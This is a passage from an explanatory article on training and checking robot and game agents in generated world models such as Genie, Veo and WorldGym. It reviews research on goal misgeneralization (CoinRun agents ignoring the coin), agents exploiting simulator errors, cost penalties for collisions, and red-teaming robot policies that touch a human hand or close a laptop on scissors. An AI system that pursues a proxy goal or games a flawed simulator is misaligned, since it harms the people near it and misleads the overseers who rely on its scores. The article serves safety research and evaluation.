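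In this method, a "world" is a starting frame from the recordings plus a rollout length. Half the time, the program picks both at random. The rest of the time it returns to an earlier choice, favouring those with a high score for learning potential and those it has not used for a while. The score depends on surprise:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\max(0,\delta_k)$$

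$V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from state $s$, so $\delta$ is positive when things go better than expected. The factor $\gamma\lambda$ is below 1, so it gives less weight to later values of $\delta$. $T$ is the length of the rollout.

For example, suppose an agent makes a four-step attempt to open a drawer, with $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 for opening it. If the agent always opens this drawer, it expects a reward of 1 and gets it, so the score is 0. If it never opens the drawer, it expects no reward and gets none, so the score is also 0. If it succeeds half the time and expects 0.5, a success produces a surprise of 0.5 at the last step and a score of about 0.43. The program therefore keeps returning to drawers that the agent opens only some of the time.

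The table shows average scores on unseen levels of the real games, over three training runs. The second column gives the score of the best of six methods that learn from the recordings without a world model. The third gives the score of a method that uses the same world model but picks starting frames and lengths at random.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random choice | World model, curriculum | Gain of curriculum over random choice |
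|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 16% |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 | 19% |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 | 41% |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 | 17% |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 | 28% |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 33% |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 | 23% |

Random practice in the world model did little better than learning directly from the recordings, and slightly worse in two games. Nearly all the improvement came from the curriculum. The gaps are several times the variation between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Güzel and colleagues report gains of 17% to 48% over the best method without a world model. The 35% they report for Maze should be 25% by their own figures, but this doesn't change the overall result.

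After about four million of the five million training steps, the curriculum began to select much longer rollouts without being programmed to. The starting frames also became more complex, with more obstacles in CoinRun and more complex mazes.

Two cautions apply to using this method with Genie. The program chose only among recorded starting frames and did not invent new worlds from text, and all the rollouts it compared were short, between 5 and 22 steps in the random version. Its measure of surprise could also favour the simulator's errors. A drawer that opens without contact is an unexpectedly good outcome, so the program would return to it until the agent came to expect it, and by then the agent may have learned to exploit the error. If the drawer opens only at random, it could keep a high score indefinitely. Güzel and colleagues did not test for either effect, though their agents' scores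 in the real games show that any such errors did not outweigh the benefits.

### Rare dangers on request: the Waymo World Model

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, combines most of these controls in its World Model, announced in February (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3 and trained it further for driving, including to generate data from lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road recordings, but Genie 3 had already learned from a large and varied collection of video. Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its cars have never recorded, and its examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a vehicle going the wrong way and an elephant.

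Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can set the weather and time of day or describe a whole scene in words. They can use a scene layout to fix the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users, which is more precise than describing an event in text. They can also use driving commands to change what the Waymo car does, for example to take a real drive in which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have gone first. The recording only shows how the other driver behaved when the Waymo car yielded, so the model has to generate that driver's reaction to the car going first.

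Waymo clearly describes using the model for testing. It says that simulating rare scenes "creates a more rigorous safety benchmark" for the Waymo Driver, its driving software. It only implies that it also uses the model for training. It writes that the Driver has been "mastering complex scenarios" over billions of virtual miles, and that simulating the impossible helps to "prepare" it, but it describes neither a reward nor a learning rule. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) goes further than Waymo's wording and says that the scenes "train the AI". Waymo therefore appears to use the model for testing and probably also for training. It has published no measure of how faithfully the model follows its controls, and no comparison of the Driver's performance on real roads with and without the model.

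### What the data barely contained

Waymo's examples also show the main limit on all these controls. A designer can request any event, but the model generates it based on what it learned from its training footage. Güzel and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the quality of their worlds varied with the diversity of the recordings.

Training data can cover how something looks better than how it behaves. Internet video probably contains thousands of elephants, so a generated elephant can look right. It contains very little footage of elephants meeting driverless cars in traffic, so the elephant's reaction would be mostly a guess, perhaps copied from the closest training example, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

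Another Waymo scene, a snowy street lined with palm trees, shows how this could matter. With typical tyre grip, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 7 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 25 metres on packed snow. If the model shows snow but lets the car stop as if the road were dry, a test would pass a policy that brakes about 18 metres too late, and training would reward it. A separate calculation of the car's motion would prevent this error, but Waymo does not say whether it uses one.

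Waymo can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, and says this gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because the scene comes from real video. The same reasoning implies that simulated scenes based on little real footage are less reliable. Designers most want a simulator for those scenes, which are also the hardest to check because there are few recordings of the real event to compare them with.

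## Do the designers' controls settle what an agent ends up pursuing?

An agent can follow the prompts, complete the tasks and earn the rewards its designers chose, and still learn something they did not intend. This can happen because training scores measure an agent's skills directly, but reflect its dispositions only when they change the score. A skill is something the agent can do, and a disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, including in situations it never trained on. For example, a robot may have the skill to open any drawer, but whether it opens only the drawers its task requires, and whether it slows down when a child's hand is near, are dispositions.

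### Two goals with the same score

Suppose every generated kitchen has its spoons in the left-hand drawer, and the task is to fetch a spoon. One policy looks for spoons, while another goes to the left-hand drawer and takes whatever is at the front. Both score 1 in every training rollout, so which one emerges depends on things the designers don't set directly, such as the network's random starting values and the patterns it learns most easily. The difference shows only in a kitchen where the spoons are somewhere else.

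*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure without assuming that the system has any inner goal. It occurs when a system in a new situation still has the abilities the intended task needs, but its behaviour fits a different goal. The system has those abilities if a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well in that situation. Its behaviour fits a goal if an observer could describe it as carrying out that goal competently.

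In one experiment, an agent earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It kept losing points, even though it received its own past rewards as input. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck, but this hurt its score less than skilfully following the wrong bot did.

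The reward was correct throughout, so writing a better reward would not have prevented the failure.

### CoinRun: 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, using the game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

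Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested an agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a remedy from the researchers' own company, but the rerun does not depend on it.

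Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 cases. The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

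Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Varying the goal's position only slightly may not be enough, though. In a maze experiment, agents were trained to find cheese that could appear anywhere within a region near one corner, and they kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large.

Sometimes the training does not even settle what the intended goal is. Researchers trained another maze agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Even if the designer meant "find the line", the training had never included a case in which shape and colour pointed to different objects.

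These results weaken the argument that generated worlds make good training grounds because they are varied. CoinRun's agents saw 100,000 different levels, but the one feature that mattered was the same in all of them.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Even when a few levels separate the two goals, they may have too little effect on ordinary training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a mouse that earns 1 point for reaching cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, and a perfect policy averages at most 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at the policy that ignores the cheese. The paper's first theorem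 shows more generally that a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can count as near-optimal if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

The proposed remedy replaces the average score with *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible policy on a given level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

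Here $V$ is the expected score. The corner policy has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, and a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, while the policy learns to reduce it. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, it therefore keeps getting mazes where the cheese is outside the corner. By a second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of the available levels.

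Using regret also stops the adversary from choosing impossible levels. If a wall seals off the cheese, even the best policy scores 0, so the regret is 0. An adversary that looked only for low scores would choose such mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the lowest-scoring levels can still produce the wrong goal.

The researchers tested the idea in three simple grid games, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 1 in 10 to be separating in two games and about 1 in 100 in the third. The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer. The simpler one stores high-regret levels and replays them, and the more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. When the researchers computed exact regret values by solving each maze, ACCEL was robust in all three games, even at 1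 in 100,000.

The methods failed in two situations. An adversary that could only replay levels failed when no separating level ever turned up. ACCEL could prevent the failure even then, but it too failed when its edits could not create separating levels.

Second, the best possible score is usually unknown, so the practical version estimates it from the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. In the third game, agents collected keys to open chests. They trained mostly on levels with few keys and many chests, where grabbing every key is a good strategy. The separating levels had many keys and few chests. Agents rarely scored well on those by luck, so the estimate stayed too low and the adversary did not detect how badly the agent was doing. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

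The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. If it isn't, the adversary would find the right levels, but the agent would learn the wrong thing from them.

### Can a generated world supply the separating cases?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that an agent could train on separating levels in generative environment models such as Genie, or in learned world models. They tested neither, so what follows is inference.

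Cases that are visible from the start should be easy to make, because a designer can ask for spoons in a jar on the counter or edit the starting image. If the designer already suspects that the robot is learning "go to the left-hand drawer", putting the spoons elsewhere in a tenth of the kitchens may be enough, without an adversary. Regret is more useful against substitute goals that nobody suspected. An automatic curriculum in a generated world could look for them by rewriting prompts, much as ACCEL edits mazes, but it would find only the differences that its rewritten prompts can express.

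Hidden cases are harder because a closed drawer in a Genie-like world has no definite contents until the model generates them. Suppose the robot goes to the left-hand drawer out of habit, in a kitchen that should expose the habit. The model has learned that kitchen drawers often contain spoons, so it may generate spoons there, and the habit earns a reward. A programmed simulator would leave the drawer empty.

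Regret would also be harder to estimate, because a simulator error could mislead the adversary much as it could mislead a curriculum based on surprise. If a locked drawer opens once by mistake, the highest recorded score becomes 1, although the best achievable score is 0. The estimated regret then stays near 1 however well the robot behaves.

Short rollouts can also leave out situations where the intended goal and a similar one call for different behavior. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly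 like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Designers of generated worlds keep rollouts short to limit the model's errors, but a short rollout shows the agent only the start of each task. For example, if every attempt ends as soon as the drawer opens, a robot never learns whether to stop pulling.

### Could missing consequences make an agent careless?

A related worry is that the score may omit some harms. In a generated kitchen, a robot might knock a glass that does not break or bump a person who shows no pain. Or the glass might break, but the reward model checks only whether the drawer is open. Training reinforces whatever came before a high score, and a careless movement is often quicker than a careful one. The robot might therefore learn to be careless and act the same way around real glasses and people.

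The argument combines two problems. If the model never shows the damage, the robot cannot learn from the images that its movement causes any, and the video needs to improve. If the model shows the damage but the reward doesn't account for it, the robot may be able to predict the breakage but has no reason to avoid it, so the reward needs a penalty.

An agent can learn restraint when the consequences of its actions affect its score. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared almost every tree and then earned next to nothing for a long period. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. It could learn this because its world continued long enough for the loss to affect its score. A world that resets after a minute would probably end before the loss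 occurred.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that carelessness pays. It has three possible effects on the score:

- If brushing past the glasses makes no difference to success, the scores neither encourage nor discourage it.
- If it raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, and the designers train only on successful attempts, it spreads as the drawer twitch did, but more slowly. A habit present in 5% of attempts would reach about a third of them after ten rounds, provided the success rates stayed the same.
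- If a toppled glass blocks the drawer, training discourages carelessness without any penalty.

A reward for speed makes the second case more likely. SIMA 2's judge, for example, gave higher scores to more direct routes, but the SIMA Team did not report whether the agent also became hastier.

### Scoring the harm

Designers can reply that they are free to score consequences too. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, did this with a latent world model instead of a video one. Their simulated robots had to reach a place or push a box while avoiding other objects, in a set of programmed environments called Safety-Gymnasium. Hazardous behaviour added to a separate total, the *cost*. The world model learned to predict cost alongside reward, and one version of the method trained the policy in 15-step simulated rollouts to maximise, in simplified form,

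$$J^R-\lambda\,(J^C-b)$$

where $J^R$ is the expected total reward, $J^C$ the expected total cost and $b$ the allowed cost. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy exceeds its allowance.

On five camera-based tasks, this version of SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method that also combined a world model with a cost limit, and incurred 94.3% less cost. The reward matters because a robot that stands still also incurs no cost. On two tasks, SafeDreamer matched the reward of Dreamer 3, which does not account for cost, while keeping its cost close to zero.

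Another version relies on a planner for caution instead. Before each move, the planner simulates many possible action sequences, discards those whose predicted cost is too high and picks the most rewarding of the rest. The policy network only suggests candidate sequences and learns from reward alone, so nothing would make it cautious without the planner.

SafeDreamer is good evidence that an explicit cost can produce cautious behaviour through a learned model. But the robots kept gathering experience in the programmed environment, so the world model could learn from actual collisions. Huang and colleagues also trained the robots on each task separately and tested them on those same tasks.

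### A collision cost in generated video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applied the idea to robot policies that practise in generated video. The researchers recorded 1,500 attempts for each set of tasks in a programmed simulator, half of them with collisions, and trained a small network to predict contact. The network's inputs are the world model's internal state and the policy's next eight actions. It doesn't need the frames that follow, so in principle it can penalise a collision that the video would not show. In a test on one task, collision-free success was 48% when the network used these inputs and 36% when it used only the predicted future.

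The method calculates two GRPO advantages for each attempt, one for reward and one for cost, and subtracts the second from the first:

$$A^{\text{safe}}_i=A^r_i-\eta A^c_i$$

If one of the three successes and one of the five failures in the group of eight drawer attempts hit a glass, and each collision has a cost of 1, the two colliding attempts have a cost advantage of about +1.62 and the other six about −0.54. With the weight $\eta$ at 0.2, the success that hit a glass still has a combined advantage of +0.88, against +1.32 for the other two successes, so training reinforces all three. Training discourages the colliding success only if $\eta$ exceeds about 0.75, and at a weight of 1 its combined advantage is −0.41.

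*SafeDojo* raises the weight when the average predicted cost exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise, but results still depended heavily on the starting value. On one task, collision-free success was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Too high a weight also lowered overall success.

The table compares policies on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with obstacles. Level I puts obstacles near the target object, and Level II puts them farther away along the robot's path. All the policies trained on Level I only. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the published rates.

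| Policy | Level I success | Share of those without a collision | Level II success | Share of those without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (imitation only) | 52.1% | 75% | 52.1% | 83% |
| WMPO (world model, success reward only) | 60.6% | 74% | 55.8% | 83% |
| WoVR (world model, success reward only) | 50.6% | 74% | 50.1% | 88% |
| SafeVLA (collision limit, no world model) | 54.3% | 83% | 56.5% | 88% |
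| SafeDojo (world model and collision cost) | 64.5% | 83% | 57.0% | 87% |

On Level I, about three quarters of successes were free of collisions both before and after practice with a reward for success alone. This is evidence against the strong claim that a robot grows steadily more careless when practice doesn't score collisions, at least over a short training run. But the robot didn't become more careful either, and because WMPO succeeded more often than the starting policy, successes that included a collision rose from about 13 to 16 per 100 attempts.

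The collision cost raised the clean share to 83%. SafeVLA reached the same share without a world model, so the improvement probably comes from scoring collisions rather than from generated video. On a real robot arm, *SafeDojo*'s policy had the best average collision-free success over five tasks, at 70%, though the researchers urge caution because they ran few trials.

### What a cost signal can miss

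Even a well-chosen cost is only predicted while the agent practises. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) derives a bound on the gap between a policy's predicted and real costs. The gap depends on the model's one-step errors, averaged over the situations the real system reaches. If the predicted cost is below the limit by at least a calculated margin, the real cost over the same number of steps also stays within the limit.

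If a designer accepts 5 collisions per 100 attempts and the margin is 3, the policy's predicted rate must be 2 per 100 or less. The errors are averages over what the real robot encounters, so the designer has to measure them on the real robot, and again when the policy changes. Without such a margin, model exploitation could make a careless policy look safer than a careful one.

A cost also covers only what somebody thought to label. *SafeDojo* labels whether the robot touched an obstacle, not how hard it hit or how close it came, so brushing a cushion counts the same as crushing a cup. Collisions are easy to label because a programmed simulator detects contact, but distress is much harder. A designer could use a vision-language model to judge whether a generated person looks frightened, but the judgment would be reliable only if generated people reacted as real ones do.

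### Do pretrained agents bring human norms with them?

Designers can also reply that many robot policies start from large models trained on human text and images, and then learn from demonstrations. Such a policy might already tend to handle glasses carefully and keep its distance from people. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, like Dreamer 4's, would help preserve those habits. This is a plausible inference, but no experiment described here tested it in a generated world.

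There are reasons not to rely on a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The starting policy in *SafeDojo* learned the tasks only from collision-free demonstrations, yet a quarter of its successes on Level I included a collision. The collisions may reflect poor control more than indifference to safety, but the objects would have broken either way. The penalty is also optional, and both *SafeDojo* and World-Gymnast trained without it.

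Pretrained language models have shown the same kind of failure as the CoinRun agents. Shah and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave informative answers even when they were harmful. They also gave Gopher, a large DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Each example included requests for the values of exactly two unknowns before the answer. When they gave Gopher an expression with no unknowns, it produced questions like "What's 6?", following the pattern in the examples rather than its instructions to give the answer once all the values were known. Both models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones would probably handle that expression correctly. But a robot that practises for thousands of rollouts receives far more than ten examples of what earns a reward.

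### Has anyone measured dispositions?

A limited search found no experiment that trained an agent in a Genie-like world and then measured its dispositions as well as its task success. This is unsurprising given the field's priorities. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, judges world models by measurable gains in planning, learning and other behaviour. It lists long-term consistency, uncertainty and transfer between robot bodies among the open problems, but not what agents trained this way go on to pursue.

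The closest evidence comes from Level II of *SafeDojo*, which tested policies on layouts they had not trained on. If the collision cost had taught general caution, the policy trained with it should have stood out there. Of its successes, 87% were clean, compared with 83% for the starting policy and 88% for WoVR, which had never received a collision cost. The cost made the robot more careful around obstacles like those it had practised with, but there is little sign that this caution extended further. Level II may also be a weak test of caution, since even the starting policy's successes were mostly clean. Because training had scored collisions, neither level could show how the robot treats harms that nobody scored, such as a spill or a frightened child.

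## How can an agent trained this way be checked before use?

Before designers put a robot trained in generated kitchens into a real one, they have to find out how it will behave there. Testing it in another generated kitchen is open to an objection that the technology writer Ben Dickson raised when DeepMind announced Genie 3. In TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3*, he describes a "reliability paradox", which he credits to Philip of the video channel AI Explained, and asks how agents trained in generated worlds could ever be fully reliable if those worlds contain inaccurate physics.

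The paradox arises from a lack of ground truth, an independent record of what really happens. A Genie world contains only images, so nothing in it can show whether a particular pull should have opened the drawer.

The Genie 3 researchers partly accept the objection. According to Dickson, they say that the simulations cannot guarantee that an agent will perform correctly in the real world, but can show that it is unreliable if it fails in them. However, the simulator can also cause the failure, as DreamDojo did with the can of soup. A simulated failure is therefore a good reason to try the same thing on the real robot, since only the real attempt shows whether the agent or the simulator caused it.

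To make up for the missing ground truth, researchers have run the same policies on a real robot and in the generated world and measured how well the results agree.

### Gemini Robotics policies in a Veo simulator

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues made this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), with more than 1,600 attempts on a real two-armed robot. Their simulator was Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, further trained on robot recordings. It takes the current camera images and a sequence of robot poses, and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. They tested eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitating demonstrations on real robots.

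The first test used familiar conditions. It had five tasks, such as putting a bar into the top pocket of a lunch bag, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. Each simulated attempt began with the real robot's first camera images and lasted eight seconds, and a person judged whether it succeeded. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. The predicted rates were consistently too low, so a designer could have used them to choose the best version but not to estimate how often it would succeed.

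The researchers measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the simulator predicts 55%, 25% and 30%. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 10 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. That is a good score, although every predicted rate is at least 20 points too low.

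The researchers then tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to change a photograph of the scene in one of four ways: adding a coloured cloth to the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. A second version of Veo filled in the other three camera views. They then set up the same scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more, and the new object most. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86, but with only four points, unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. They also used Veo to compare five policies under each kind of change. This worked well for the cloth and toys, but with new objects all the policies did so badly that there was little to rank.

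The videos also helped to explain the failures, which a success rate alone can't do. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest policy reached for a banana instead, and it often made this kind of mistake with unfamiliar objects.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator for red teaming, which means searching for situations in which a system behaves badly. They generated tabletop scenes, each paired with an instruction, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter the pairs. They kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, the safe action depended on both the image and the instruction, and something was ambiguous. For example, the instruction might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was dangerous, or a person's hand might be in the way. They left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach over electronics,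 because a separate filter could refuse those without running the policy.

In one generated scene, a robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a human hand on the way. In another, the robot obeyed "close the laptop" without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The robot behaved the same way when these scenes were rebuilt with real props.

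These examples show that the simulator can find real hazards, but a designer would also need to know how often it misses real hazards and how often it predicts false ones. Each attempt lasts only eight seconds, and the simulator has trouble with small objects in contact and can make objects appear from nowhere.

### WorldGym and newer evaluators

WorldGym, the video model in which World-Gymnast's policies practised, was first built to test policies. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained the first version on recordings from nine kinds of robot and on data from LIBERO, the programmed simulator. GPT-4o judged from selected frames whether each attempt succeeded. To check the results, the researchers ran a simulated robot's policies in both LIBERO and the learned model.

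The learned model ranked the policies correctly, but it scored a policy too low when its actions resembled those in the model's training data and too high when they did not. The real differences between the policies must have been large enough that these errors did not change the ranking. The errors are worrying for an agent that has changed a lot through reinforcement learning, because its actions are unlike those in the training data.

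Yang writes in *WorldGym* that a later version started from photographs of real robot scenes, and that its success rates correlated highly with real ones. A secondary summary, Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, gives the correlation as 0.78.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026) reports much closer agreement between simulated and real results for its world model, HF-WM. It tests the model on six general-purpose policies from the RoboArena leaderboard, using the same 90 sessions for each, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. The correlation with real success rates was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. But HF-WM received the first image and the policy's action sequence for the whole session, so the policy never had to react to a generated frame. Predicting the results of given actions is easier than simulating the world for a policy that has not yet run, where a small error in one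 frame can change the next action.

A model can have a high correlation and a low MMRV and still have a constant bias, and other 2026 models tend to overestimate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) ran three policies in two world models, and both made the tasks easier than in reality. The size of that bias is uncertain because each policy had only five real attempts per task. *DreamTrue* reduced a similar bias with further training, which cut its average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and its overall bias to +0.4 points. Like HF-WM, it was predicting the results of fixed actions.

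The direction of a simulator's error matters more in a safety check than in a ranking. A simulator that scores policies too low, as Veo does, wastes some real trials on policies that were fine, while one that scores them too high lets a bad policy through.

The model that judges the videos can also make errors. Quevedo and colleagues found that GPT-4o rarely passed a failed attempt in their test videos, but *RoboWorld* shows it scoring some attempts 4 or 5 out of 5 when the scene had hardly changed. Choromanski and colleagues avoided this by having people score every video.

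A generated video can correctly predict whether a robot will succeed at a task but mislead its designer about why. Zhang and colleagues describe a clothes-collecting robot that picks up a cloth and drops it. In the generated video, the robot tries to pick up the basket instead. Both attempts fail, but a designer who trusted the video would try to fix the robot's planning when the problem was its grip.

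### Why the training world cannot certify its own policy

In a statement about Genie 4 quoted in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, Google says that "training and testing AI agents in truer-to-life environments" brings their deployment closer. Training and testing an agent in the same world model creates a problem that at least the Veo study above did not face, because its policies had learned from real demonstrations.

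A policy's score in a world model is its real score plus an error:

$$\hat S(\pi)=S(\pi)+e(\pi)$$

If a policy $\pi$ learned outside the model, its training did not push $e(\pi)$ in a particular direction. Suppose five such policies score about 20 points lower in the model than on the robot. A designer can reasonably add 20 points to the model score of a sixth that learned the same way. This correction does not apply to a policy that practised in the model, because training raised the whole sum, including $e(\pi)$. The right correction for that policy is unknown.

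The drawer twitch from earlier shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the trained policy twitches in 60% of attempts and pulls properly in the rest. The twitch always works in the training model and never in reality, while a proper pull works half the time in both. The policy then succeeds in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, of attempts in the model, but only 20% on a real drawer. Ten thousand more generated attempts would only measure the 80% more precisely. Even the worst of the Doom agents would have easily passed a test run in its training model.

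Wu and colleagues warn more generally that a simulator's agreement with reality depends on which policies the researchers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artifact. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, observe that hallucinated rollouts stay visually fluent, so watching the videos may not expose the problem. They hypothesise that hallucination concentrates where the training data is thin. If so, a designer could at least measure how far a policy's attempts stray from that data and distrust the scores of the attempts that stray furthest.

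The problem is milder for imitation, because a person recording demonstrations isn't searching thousands of attempts for whatever scores best. People can still fall into habits that suit the simulator, though. Wang and colleagues use their Interactive World Simulator both to collect demonstrations and to test policies, and report a strong correlation between performance in the simulator and in the real world.

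The world model used for training is still useful for rejecting policies. An agent that cannot open drawers even in the world where it practised isn't ready for a real kitchen.

### Four independent checks

The easiest independent check is to test the agent in a separately trained world model. If the twitch exploits a fault in only the first model, the policy above would score 20% in the second, and the drop from 80% would reveal the fault. If the second model learned from similar recordings, however, the twitch might work there half the time. The score would then be 50%, low enough to raise suspicion but still 30 points too high. The second model therefore needs different training data, and preferably a different design and judge. Designers also have to use it sparingly, because if they keep adjusting the policy until it passes, they are training against the second model too.

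Training a second model need not take much computing power. The first WorldGym, though small by current standards, trained in five days on two Nvidia A100 processors. Running the tests also takes less work than using a robot, because nobody has to reset a table between attempts. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated WorldGym's evaluation with 17 tasks, 10 starting frames per task and three attempts per frame, for a total of 510 attempts per policy.

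A programmed simulator has a true state, so a drawer does not open without contact and a test can check whether it is open. Jin and colleagues tested their policies in one such simulator, RoboTwin. Building one takes the labour that generated worlds were supposed to save. Choromanski and colleagues write that closing the visual gap between a simulator and reality can take months of expert work, and that soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate. A policy may also score low because of the simulator's graphics, as World-Gymnast's starting policy may have done in SIMPLER.

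Real-world trials in scenes not used for training measure an agent's performance directly, but they can miss rare accidents. If a robot completes $n$ attempts without an accident, its accident rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that a robot hits someone's hand in fewer than one attempt in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a hit, a test researchers can't run with real hands.

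Staged release means putting the agent into real use gradually, at a few sites and low speeds, with a person ready to take over, though the first evidence of a problem may be an injury. The comma.ai road trial gathered far more driving than a laboratory could, but under favourable conditions, since a driver could switch the policy off.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
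|---|---|---|---|
| The training world model | Missing skills | Tricks learned in that model | Computing |
| A separate world model | Tricks that work only in the first model | Errors both models share, and anything involving touch | A second training run, plus real trials to calibrate it |
| A programmed simulator | Impossible physics, such as drawers that open without contact | Visual differences, soft objects, human reactions | Building scenes |
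| Held-out real trials | Any failure common in the tested scenes | Rare or dangerous events | Robot time, resets and supervision |
| Staged release | Situations nobody thought to test | Problems too rare for the trial period | Monitoring, delay and possible harm |

The checks work best when those that need the fewest resources come first. Choromanski and colleagues recommend combining large-scale simulated testing with careful small-scale tests on hardware. In their laptop experiment, simulation revealed the hazard, and a hardware test with a few props confirmed it.

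### Checking dispositions as well as success

The robot that closed a laptop on a pair of scissors followed its instruction, so a judge checking only whether the laptop was closed would have recorded a success. That score would have hidden the robot's disposition, just as the CoinRun agents' training scores hid that they were not pursuing the coin.

Most work on evaluation has focused on success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model should preserve policies' ranking, success and risk profile, but its main measure is agreement between success rates.

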